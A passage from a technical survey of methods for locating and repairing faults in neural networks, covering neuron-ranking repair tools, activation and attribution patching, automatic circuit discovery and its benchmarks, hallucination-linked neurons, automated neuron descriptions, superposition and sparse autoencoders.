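In the fairness repairs, changing random neurons removed more unfairness than changing the ones CARE chose, but it reduced accuracy much more. A network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure, so damage to the network can look like a successful repair. CARE's advantage is clear for backdoors and safety violations. The comparison with searching all neurons is less informative, because Sun and colleagues gave that search the same time limit even though it had many more weights to adjust, and it did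 not finish.

CARE changes one neuron at a time, so it can miss paired faults like those in the first section. Holding a neuron at a fixed value can also cause spoofing. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Sun and colleagues searched only the later layers of their three backdoored image classifiers, the largest with 107,595 neurons.

### Departures from a normal pattern

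*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) compares a failing input with the way the network normally handles its correct class. It records which neurons in one layer are on or off for many correctly classified inputs. A decision tree, a learning algorithm that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, then finds on/off patterns that many inputs of a class share. When an input of that class fails, *NNrepair* treats every neuron whose state differs from the most common pattern as suspicious.

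In their small worked example, the second hidden layer has two neurons, and correct inputs of class 0 always leave the first one off and the second one on. A misclassified input of class 0 turns both on, so the first neuron is suspicious. To choose among its incoming weights, NNrepair uses:

weight score = average signal through the weight on failing inputs − average signal on passing inputs

A weight's signal is the absolute value of the weight times the sending neuron's activation. The suspicious neuron has two incoming weights, with signals of 2.0 and 2.81. NNrepair selects the second weight, and changing it from −1.5 to −1.9 turns the neuron off for the failing input and corrects the output.

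Unlike DeepFault's counts, this comparison can flag a neuron that is silent when it should be active. But it finds nothing if the failing input already produces the right activation pattern. In an example from Usman and colleagues, the input (0.6, 1.0) turns on the same neurons as a correctly classified neighbour, but the network mislabels it because those neurons have the wrong values. NNrepair then moves to the last layer and simply treats the output neuron for the correct class as suspicious.

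Correctly classified inputs can also depart from the pattern for their class. In the digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers that Usman and colleagues tested, the chosen patterns covered on average between about 1,000 and 2,500 of some 6,000 training inputs per class, and the networks classified most of the remaining inputs correctly. A departure from the pattern is therefore only weak evidence that something is wrong. The method listed only one to ten neurons in layers of 100 to 512, but Usman and colleagues did not compare these lists with random lists of the same length.

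INNER, introduced by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair*, uses probes to estimate how much each neuron contributes to unwanted behaviour. A probe is a simple model trained to predict something, such as the correct label, from a hidden layer's activations. They tested INNER on backdoors, wrong predictions and adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause an error. Other repair methods also improved when they were given the neurons INNER had selected. This is good evidence that INNER locates relevant neurons, because the result does not depend on INNER's own way of changing weights. The general weakness of probes is that they show what information a layer contains, but the network may not use that information.

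### Comparing with an earlier checkpoint

Networks sometimes lose abilities during training. NeuRecover takes advantage of this by comparing the final network with a checkpoint, a copy saved earlier. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, sort the inputs into those that got worse between the two copies (right before, wrong now) and those that improved. A weight has to pass three tests:

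1. It is among the weights that changed most between the two copies.
2. It ranks high for both gradient and forward impact on the inputs that got worse.
3. It does not rank high for both on the inputs that improved.

Tokui and colleagues tried this on nine combinations of network and image collection, and then left out the first or the third test to see whether it was needed. On average, the repaired networks got these shares of inputs right or wrong:

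| Tests used | Former errors now right | Formerly correct inputs now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Without the first | 13.5% | 4.0% |
| Without the third | 13.8% | 5.4% |

Protecting improved inputs clearly limits the damage. Requiring a large change in the weight limits it much less and reduces the number of errors corrected. Even with all three tests, the networks lost an average of 0.6 points of accuracy, because they started with far more correct answers than errors.

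NeuRecover needs a saved checkpoint, and it can learn only from errors that the network did not make earlier. In these networks, between 7% and 41% of the final errors on test images had been correct answers one round of training before, and NeuRecover cannot learn from the rest. Tokui and colleagues trained these networks for only ten rounds, which they note was not enough. A fully trained network may change too little between its last checkpoints to provide many such errors.

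### What the methods were tested on

| Method | What it needs besides the network | What it returns | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFault | Passing and failing inputs | A ranking of neurons | Digits, small photographs |
| Arachne | Passing and failing inputs | A few weights | Clothing, photographs, road signs, faces, airline tweets |
| I-REPAIR | Misclassified and correct inputs | Weights | Feed-forward networks |
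| CARE | A measure of the misbehaviour and sample inputs | The top 10% of neurons | Personal data, digits, clothing, road signs, aircraft advice |
| NNrepair | Passing and failing inputs | A few neurons in one layer and some of their weights | Digits and photographs, with and without attacks |
| INNER | Examples of the unwanted behaviour | Neurons | Backdoors, adversarial attacks, wrong predictions |
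| NeuRecover | An earlier checkpoint and labelled inputs | Weights | Road signs, photographs, clothing |

The tested networks are mostly image classifiers, and all the tests date from before 2025. The exceptions are small. CARE's networks for personal data and aircraft advice have 139 to 305 neurons, and Sohn and colleagues' network for tweets has a single hidden layer of 256 units. None of the networks generates text. The results show that the scores can identify useful neurons in small classifiers with fixed labels, but these results are weak evidence about large language models.

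### A neuron that only carries the symptom

A high score may show only that a neuron behaves differently when the network fails. Suppose neuron U is active on all 100 inputs in the earlier example, but its activation is far too high on the 10 failing ones. A later neuron, V, turns on only when U is that high. V is then active on every failure and no success, so both formulas give it the maximum score of 1. U ranks below V even though the fault began in U, because U gets 0.50 from Tarantula and 0.32 from Ochiai, the same as any neuron that is always active.

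This weakness is most serious for counts, activation patterns and probes, which record associations. Gradient scores measure the effect of a change, but only a tiny one. Arachne's forward impact measures how much signal passes through a weight, whether or not the signal is wrong. A neuron can even score highly because it responds to difficult inputs and helps the network get them right. If a classifier often fails on dark photographs, a neuron that detects darkness will look suspicious even if the network would do worse without it.

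Researchers can check the ranking by ablating each of the top-ranked neurons, as in a manual search, and measuring the change on both failing and passing inputs. If ablating V has almost no effect on the output, they can rule it out. If ablating the darkness neuron causes more errors, it was not a fault. If ablating V removes the errors, V is a fault too, like the two LLaMA-2 neurons behind the repeated-word failure, but they cannot tell from the ablation alone that the problem started in U.

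A ranking reduces the computation these checks need. DeepFault's scores take only one forward pass over the test inputs, however many neurons there are. Ablating the top 50 neurons one at a time takes 50 more passes, and ablating every pair among them takes 1,225. Testing pairs would catch some of the joint faults that CARE misses by searching one neuron at a time, but testing every pair in the network with 107,595 neurons would take almost 5.8 billion passes. Testing only the top 50 works only if the faulty neuron is among them, and U, with a score of 0.50, might not be.

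## Tracing errors inside language models

The rankings in the previous section come from comparing many failing inputs with many passing ones, in classifiers that choose from a short list of labels. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so researchers usually study a single choice, such as "Mary" or "John". They run the model on two nearly identical prompts and copy activations from one run into the other to find which parts of the model affect the choice.

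### What each part adds to the hidden state

Most language models are transformers, which update each token's hidden state layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which contains several attention heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of neurons. Both blocks take the hidden state as input and add their output to it, so the hidden state is a running sum, often called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns this sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

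While attention heads move information between tokens, an MLP neuron works on one token at a time. Its input weights determine how active it is. Its output weights form a list as long as the hidden state, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the neuron's write vector. The block multiplies each write vector w by its neuron's activation a and adds up the results:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

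In models such as Llama and Qwen, each neuron has two sets of input weights, called gate and up weights, and its activation is the product of the results from the two sets. Even a small model such as Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, with 10,240 in each of its 34 layers.

Because every block adds to the same sum, the output of each head or neuron reaches all later layers directly. Researchers call a link from one component to a later one an edge. A circuit made of edges is more specific than a list of components because it also identifies which later components use each output.

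### Patching one pair of prompts

Activation patching needs a pair of prompts that differ in one relevant detail. For the name task from the manual circuit work, the original prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other prompt replaces the second "John" with "Anna", so the prompt no longer favors "Mary" over "John" as the next word. The measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

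1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the lead.
2. Run it on the second prompt, record the lead again and save all the activations.
3. Run the original prompt once more, but replace the activation of one component with the saved one. Let everything after it recompute.
4. Record the new lead and calculate the effect:

normalised effect = (original lead − patched lead) / (original lead − lead on second prompt)

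Suppose the lead is 4 on the original prompt, 0 on the second and 1 after patching one head. The effect is (4 − 1) / (4 − 0) = 75%, so the model loses three quarters of its lead without that head's normal output.

Researchers can also copy a component's activation from the original run into the second, which they call denoising. The reverse is called noising. In denoising, the numerator is the patched lead minus the lead on the second prompt, and the effect is the share of the lead that the component restores. The two directions can produce opposite results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the lead, patching one of them in the original run changes nothing, while restoring one in the second run brings back the whole lead.

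To trace an error, a researcher can pair a prompt on which the model fails with a similar one on which it succeeds, and measure how much higher the wrong answer scores than the correct one in the failed run. If copying one activation from the successful run into the failed run removes that gap, the component that produced the activation is a candidate for repair, though the fault may lie in an earlier component.

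Patching uses a value that the component produces on some input, which reduces the risk of spoofing compared with zero or mean ablation. But the result depends on the second prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the second prompt swaps a name for a random one, the test is about choosing the right name over a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

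Patching one component at a time also gives misleading results for components that have backups, such as the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the main copying heads and 0.74 for the backups, which wrongly ranked the backups higher. They then held varying sets of later components at their original activations during each patch, so that these could not compensate. The measured effect rose to 1.16 for the main heads and fell to 0.60 for the backups.

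### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let h be a component's activation on the original prompt, h′ its activation on the second prompt, and m(h) the lead as a function of that activation. A Taylor expansion around h gives:

m(h′) = m(h) + (h′ − h) × m′(h) + terms in (h′ − h)² and higher powers

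Leaving out the higher terms gives the estimate:

change in lead ≈ (patched activation − original activation) × gradient

If the activation is a list of numbers, the products are added up. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every component.

The estimate is exact if the lead changes linearly between h and h′, but can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, a later part of the network might cap a signal, so that the lead equals h up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the second, patching lowers the lead from 1 to 0, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at h = 3 is 0. Curvature also causes errors. If the lead is h² and patching raises h from 1 to 3, the lead grows by 8, but the gradient at h = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

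Integrated gradients replace the single gradient with an average over points between the two activations. In the capped example, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 over the rest. The average is 1/3, and (0 − 3) × 1/3 gives the correct change of −1. In practice the average uses only a few points:

| Method | Estimated change in lead |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −1 |
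| Gradient at the original activation | 0 |
| Average over 5 evenly spaced points | −0.6 |
| Average over 100 evenly spaced points | −0.99 |

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient formula to edges, and EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. One version of EAP-IG blends the two prompts' input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent their tokens) and runs the model on each blend. Another blends the activations layer by layer, which takes more runs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as its default.

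AtP\*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses two failures of attribution patching. When an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token, it is saturated and its gradient can be misleadingly small, so AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly instead of using their gradient. A component can also affect the output by two routes whose effects nearly cancel, which makes its estimated total effect close to zero. To prevent this cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the results.

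*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that, even with averaging, patching many edges together moves the activations off the path used to calculate the scores. This may be why CEAP, another path-based method, finds more repeatable circuits than EAP-IG but not consistently more accurate ones.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues applied integrated gradients to single MLP neurons. They used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and prompts that leave out part of a fact, such as the name of a capital city. A neuron's score is:

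score = activation × average gradient of the right answer's probability as the activation rises from 0 to its actual value

One method is to score neurons on several wordings of the same fact and keep those that rank high for most of the wordings. This filters out neurons that respond only to a particular phrase.

The starting point is zero instead of an activation from a second prompt. When only one neuron changes, the average gradient times the distance exactly equals the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. The score therefore shares the weakness of zero ablation, because it also counts the contribution the neuron makes on every prompt.

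### Searching for a circuit automatically

A ranking does not say where to stop, or whether the top components work together. ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, builds a circuit by removing edges:

1. Start with all the edges in the model, and choose a threshold.
2. Take the component nearest the output, and select one of the edges leading into it.
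3. Replace the signal on that edge with the signal from the second prompt.
4. Measure how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model.
5. If the increase is below the threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
6. Repeat for every edge, working back towards the input.

Conmy and colleagues tested the program ACDC on a circuit that people had found by hand in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. ACDC found all five types of component in the circuit, though not necessarily every component. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were already in the manual account, so it added no spurious ones.

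The threshold determines the size of the circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a circuit of 129 edges with a threshold of 0.005 and 52 with 0.02, in a small model that completes descriptions of computer code. The order of removal can also affect which edges remain. If two edges back each other up, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and must then keep the other.

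Testing each edge in the current circuit, as ACDC does, seems worth the extra computation when the circuit has to be small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares methods on one task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to do about as well.

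### Standings on a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods on the same terms. Its circuit track has four kinds of task (names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method ranks the edges or components. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, patches everything else, and measures how much of the right answer's lead remains:

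faithfulness = (lead in the circuit − lead with everything patched) / (lead in the full model − lead with everything patched)

A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same lead as the full model. Two scores summarise the results over all sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. On the name task, some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues reported in 2025 were:

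| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Averaging the gradients made a large difference for Qwen and none for GPT-2. On the harder science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, plain EAP was slightly ahead, at 0.18 against 0.22 (lower is better). EAP-IG with blended inputs still did best on average. Exact patching did surprisingly poorly on Qwen, given that it calculates the effects that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on too few examples, since it is slow, and because effects measured one edge at a time do not predict what happens when many edges change together.

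*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team averaged the scores of four methods and raised CPR for GPT-2 on the name task from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, and got some of the best CMD scores.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report in *Matryoshka attribution* that, as of September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) led the official table with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. MAttr learns one score per component. At each training step, it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because k varies, MAttr evaluates components in groups of every size.

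The lead is less impressive than it looks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of it came from overshoot, which CPR rewards and CMD penalises. Overshoot occurs when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Their own method, JuntaLearner, also learns from whole sets of components, but it patches the set itself instead of everything outside it. On the benchmark's public test data, JuntaLearner did better than MAttr on CMD but worse on CPR.

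Overshoot, where a circuit does better than the full model, is a useful clue for finding faults because it means some parts outside the circuit were pushing towards the wrong answer. But a ranking that puts the most helpful parts first does not show which of the other parts cause a particular error.

### Circuits that leave out the errors

Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 versions of the name task, and it chose the wrong name in 884. They checked how often four circuits made the same choice as the model when everything outside the circuit was set to its mean. One was the manual circuit of 26 heads, and the others came from ACDC, EAP-IG and a third automatic method. All four matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors, with the manual circuit at 15.2%.

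Errors are rare in this task, so they might have little effect on the search. Giving them half the total weight in ACDC's search raised the match on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered the match on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. On one set of science questions, where 38% of the examples used in the search were errors, a gap between errors and correct answers remained for most circuit sizes. In several other cases, much of the gap disappeared when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by an equally narrow margin. Part of the problem is therefore that circuits are inaccurate when the model chooses by a narrow margin, even if it chooses correctly.

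To find the parts missing from the manual circuit, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add, each at a particular position in the sentence. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a new test set, up from 14.2%, and its match on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

The additions accounted for 137 more errors, many of which depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from a word such as "bone" with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit chose the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The object should not affect who receives it, but it altered the signals that normally steer the model away from the repeated name. This influence was not needed to explain the model's correct answers.

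### Learning which parts to switch off

RESCUE starts from the errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, look for a small set of MLP weights that can be switched off to correct wrong answers without spoiling right ones. The method has six steps:

1. Run the model on many questions and separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Have another language model correct each wrong answer with as few changes as possible.
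2. Attach a switch to every row of the MLP weight matrices. A row of the gate or up matrix holds input weights of one neuron. A row of the output matrix holds the weights from all the neurons in the layer to one number in the hidden state.
3. Freeze the weights and train the switches, so that the corrected answers become more likely while the answers that were already right stay likely.
4. Let the model write four new answers to each failed question with the chosen rows off. Score them on the final answer and the reasoning, and adjust the switches towards the better ones.
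5. Turn rows back on if the repair works without switching them off.
6. Return to the original model and train only the remaining rows on the corrected answers.

The fourth step is included because a model that writes its own solution can make an early mistake and never reach the text of the corrected answer. Switches trained only on fixed text may miss the rows that matter when this happens.

Liu and colleagues applied this to mixed errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Switching off 1.49% of the rows in Qwen3-8B raised accuracy on the collected failures from 0% to 50.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 1.40% raised it from 6% to 69%. Training those rows brought the figures to 53.5% and 75.5%, but the sets include examples that the method had learned from. The GSM8K test problems are a better measure. The table compares RESCUE with a supervised-only version, which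 skips steps 4 and 5, and with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights:

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, eight other tests | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80 | 66.63 | 73 | 62.38 |
| LoRA | 88 | 66.75 | 50 | 56.63 |
| Supervised-only | 87 | 65.00 | 73 | 60.00 |
| RESCUE | 91 | 66.63 | 77 | 61.25 |

RESCUE did best on GSM8K in both models. LoRA made Llama much worse at the task it was being trained on, which suggests poor settings more than a limit of LoRA. The Qwen comparison is fairer, and there RESCUE's advantage is three points, with a negligible difference in side effects. Each result comes from a single random seed.

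The results are stronger for narrow errors. Liu and colleagues built ten sets of 100 problems, five per model, each around one recurring mistake such as mishandling a misleading premise. Switching off less than 0.75% of the rows raised accuracy from 0–36% to 76–95%. For two mistakes per model, they also started the same training from random selections of the same number of rows. The random selections averaged at most 13.5% accuracy, compared with 90% to 95% for RESCUE on the same problems, so the choice of rows clearly matters when switching them off. They did not train random rows as in step 6, so it is less clear how much the choice of rows contributed to the final repair.

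The search could also fit the examples instead of finding a cause. Llama-3.1-8B has about a million of these rows, so 0.6% is more than 6,000 rows switched off for 100 similar problems. Liu and colleagues checked for this by rewording the problems while keeping the names, numbers and answers. Switching off the same rows still raised accuracy in all ten cases, by an average of 46 points in Llama but only 15 in Qwen. On misleading-premise problems, Qwen's accuracy rose from 2% to 93% with the original wording and from 28% to 42% with the new wording. The mistake was less common after rewording, so both the error and the located rows depended partly on the phrasing.

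On medical questions too, RESCUE corrected most of the errors it was given, but the correction hardly extended to new questions. Repair raised accuracy on the collected failures from 3% to 78.5% in Qwen and from 0% to 81% in Llama. On the public test that such questions come from, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 59% to 60% and Llama's stayed at 59%. Llama's average on the eight other tests fell by 2.6 points.

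### Neurons associated with made-up answers

Hallucinations, false answers that a model presents as fact, are harder to trace because they do not share a topic or a form. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that are more active during such answers. They asked six models general-knowledge questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every MLP neuron, they measured its contribution while the model was producing the words of the answer:

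contribution = length of the neuron's output vector / length of the whole MLP block's output vector

The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise false answers from each neuron's contribution, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. They called the neurons that had positive weights "H-Neurons". These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

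On new questions from the same collection, classifiers based on these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers based on the same number of random neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions. On questions about things that do not exist, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was right 43% of the time, which was worse than both the random-neuron classifier and guessing.

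Gao and colleagues tested the neurons' effect by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's objections and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons promote a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one example of it. They also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucinations.

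*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on two models with four billion parameters each. The selected neurons again predicted false answers, but the selection was somewhat arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. With a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection still ranked at the top.

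Suppressing the selected neurons did not reduce the errors. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on general knowledge in Gemma, and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions in MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2% and 50.4%, respectively. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because they selected neurons differently. Gao and colleagues suppressed only neurons with positive weights, and had tuned the penalty partly to preserve accuracy under suppression. Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, which could include some that are more active in true answers. Still, neither study shows that changing these neurons makes a model's factual answers more accurate.

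## Automatic descriptions of neurons and features

The methods in the previous section can rank every neuron in a language model, but they do not show what each neuron responds to. A person can find this out by reading the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, as in a manual search. Language models have too many neurons for people to check them all this way, so researchers now use other language models to describe them.

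### Writing a description and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
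2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a second copy of GPT-4 only the description and some texts, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A correlation of 1 means that the description predicts the rises and falls in activation perfectly, and 0 means that it is no help. Bills and colleagues also defined a stricter score, which puts the predicted activations into the network and measures how far the output moves:

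ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

This measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's behaviour that affects the output. It takes much more computation, so they mostly used the correlation.

The results were poor for most of the 307,200 neurons. The average score was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but described most of these as not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply when the described model was larger. A low score could mean that the neuron has no pattern that fits in a sentence, or that GPT-4 missed the pattern, since people still wrote better descriptions.

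Even a high score turned out to be weak evidence that a description was accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neurons chosen at random from the 0.6% whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active on only 64% of the sentences written to fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the sentences that activated them fitted the descriptions. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

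The original score used only ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. For example, the model can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If it uses a neuron to represent the year, replacing that neuron's activation with one from a prompt about another year should change the answer to match. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way, so switching off a neuron because of its description may not affect the related error.

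### Cheaper descriptions and better tests

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their main changes were to highlight the strongly activating tokens instead of listing a number for every token, to generate 25 descriptions per neuron and keep the best, and to train a small model to do the scoring. Because these neurons can also have negative activations, they described each neuron's most positive and most negative values separately.

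On 100 neurons, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for those of a human expert who could revise each one to improve its score. The scoring model had been trained on similar automatic descriptions, which might have biased it towards them, but they also scored higher with a model that lacked this training (0.38 against 0.34). The expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that speed describing every neuron would take over 27,000 hours. The whole automatic run cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. EleutherAI, a research group, had earlier estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 to $8,500, depending on which model writes the descriptions.

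Relying on top activations to test descriptions remains a problem for anyone tracing an error. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 texts with top activations and only five random texts. They note that neurons with a large effect on an answer often have activations below that top range, where the description may not apply. *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 paper on human scoring, makes the same criticism of existing tests and proposes a way to choose more informative inputs for people to judge.

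Other systems run a series of experiments instead of a single reading. MAIA, an agent for image models, looks at the images that activate a neuron most strongly, guesses what the neuron detects, and generates or edits images to test the guess. According to Atkinson and Feucht, MAIA found neurons that recognise a breed of dog whatever the background, and a classifier that used only these neurons did better on test images than one that used all the neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents and allows more than one description per neuron, because a single description of a neuron with several meanings tends to be vague.

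### Bible verses in a comparison of decimals

Transluce, the research organisation that produced the Llama descriptions, built them into Monitor, a debugging interface released in October 2024. When the model gives an odd answer, Monitor finds the neurons most relevant to that answer and groups them by description. The user can then switch off or strengthen a whole group and ask again.

In Transluce's best-known example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger and chose 9.11. The relevant neurons included groups described as relating to Bible verses and the September 11 attacks, and switching such neurons off reduced the error. A plausible explanation is that these neurons lead the model to treat 9.11 as coming later, since verse 11 follows verse 8 and 11 September follows 8 September.

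In a comment on *Introducing Transluce: A Letter from the Founders*, a user describes a similar repair. When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", the model answered zero. Monitor showed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons turned off, the model correctly answered two. The comment does not include tests on other words.

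People had not suspected that neurons associated with the Bible were interfering with arithmetic, so the descriptions gave them a new hypothesis to test. But the error may not start in those neurons. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studies the same mistake in the same model, attributes it to the prompt's format, and repairs it in the attention heads. Both repairs could work if the prompt's format triggers the error and the described neurons pass it on. Leaving the neurons off permanently could also harm the model's answers about the Bible.

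A neuron's label may also fail to cover everything the neuron does. Choi and colleagues found that neurons labeled "bible" were active on texts with no connection to the Bible. Switching these neurons off also removes whatever else they do.

### Three features in two neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction (a pattern across many neurons) instead of a neuron of its own. This works because only a few features are active at a time.

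Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features: decimals, dates and Bible verses. It can use three directions spaced 120 degrees apart:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals | 1 | 0 |
| Dates | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bible verses | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pattern, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. When the input is a date, the reading for dates is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) = 1, after rounding. The reading for decimals is −0.5 and the reading for Bible verses is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so both become zero. If dates and decimals are both active, their patterns add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the next layer reads each feature at only half strength. The scheme is accurate only if the features rarely occur together.

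Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them. To remove Bible verses, someone might switch off neuron 2, which has its lowest value on them. The next table shows what the next layer reads after that and two other changes, with one feature active at a time:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 off | Neuron 2 off | Bible direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals | Nothing | Decimals 1 | Decimals 1 |
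| Dates | Dates 0.75 | Dates 0.25, Bible verses 0.25 | Dates 1 |
| Bible verses | Bible verses 0.75 | Dates 0.25, Bible verses 0.25 | Nothing |

With neuron 2 off, the network can no longer distinguish dates from Bible verses. Subtracting the Bible direction in proportion to the Bible-verse reading removes the Bible-verse feature and leaves the other two features unchanged.

There are signs that real models also spread concepts across many neurons. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise a concept from the activations of several neurons. The classifiers reached an F1 score (which penalises both false positives and misses) of 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons. Bills and colleagues also adjusted directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL until GPT-4 could describe them well. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these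 directions scored 0.718 on average, while single neurons in that layer scored 0.147. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the procedure chose them to maximise that score.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual way to look for such directions is to train a second, smaller network on the first network's activations. This sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of directions from a large learned set, using as few of them as possible. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

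- feature strengths: z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)
- reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
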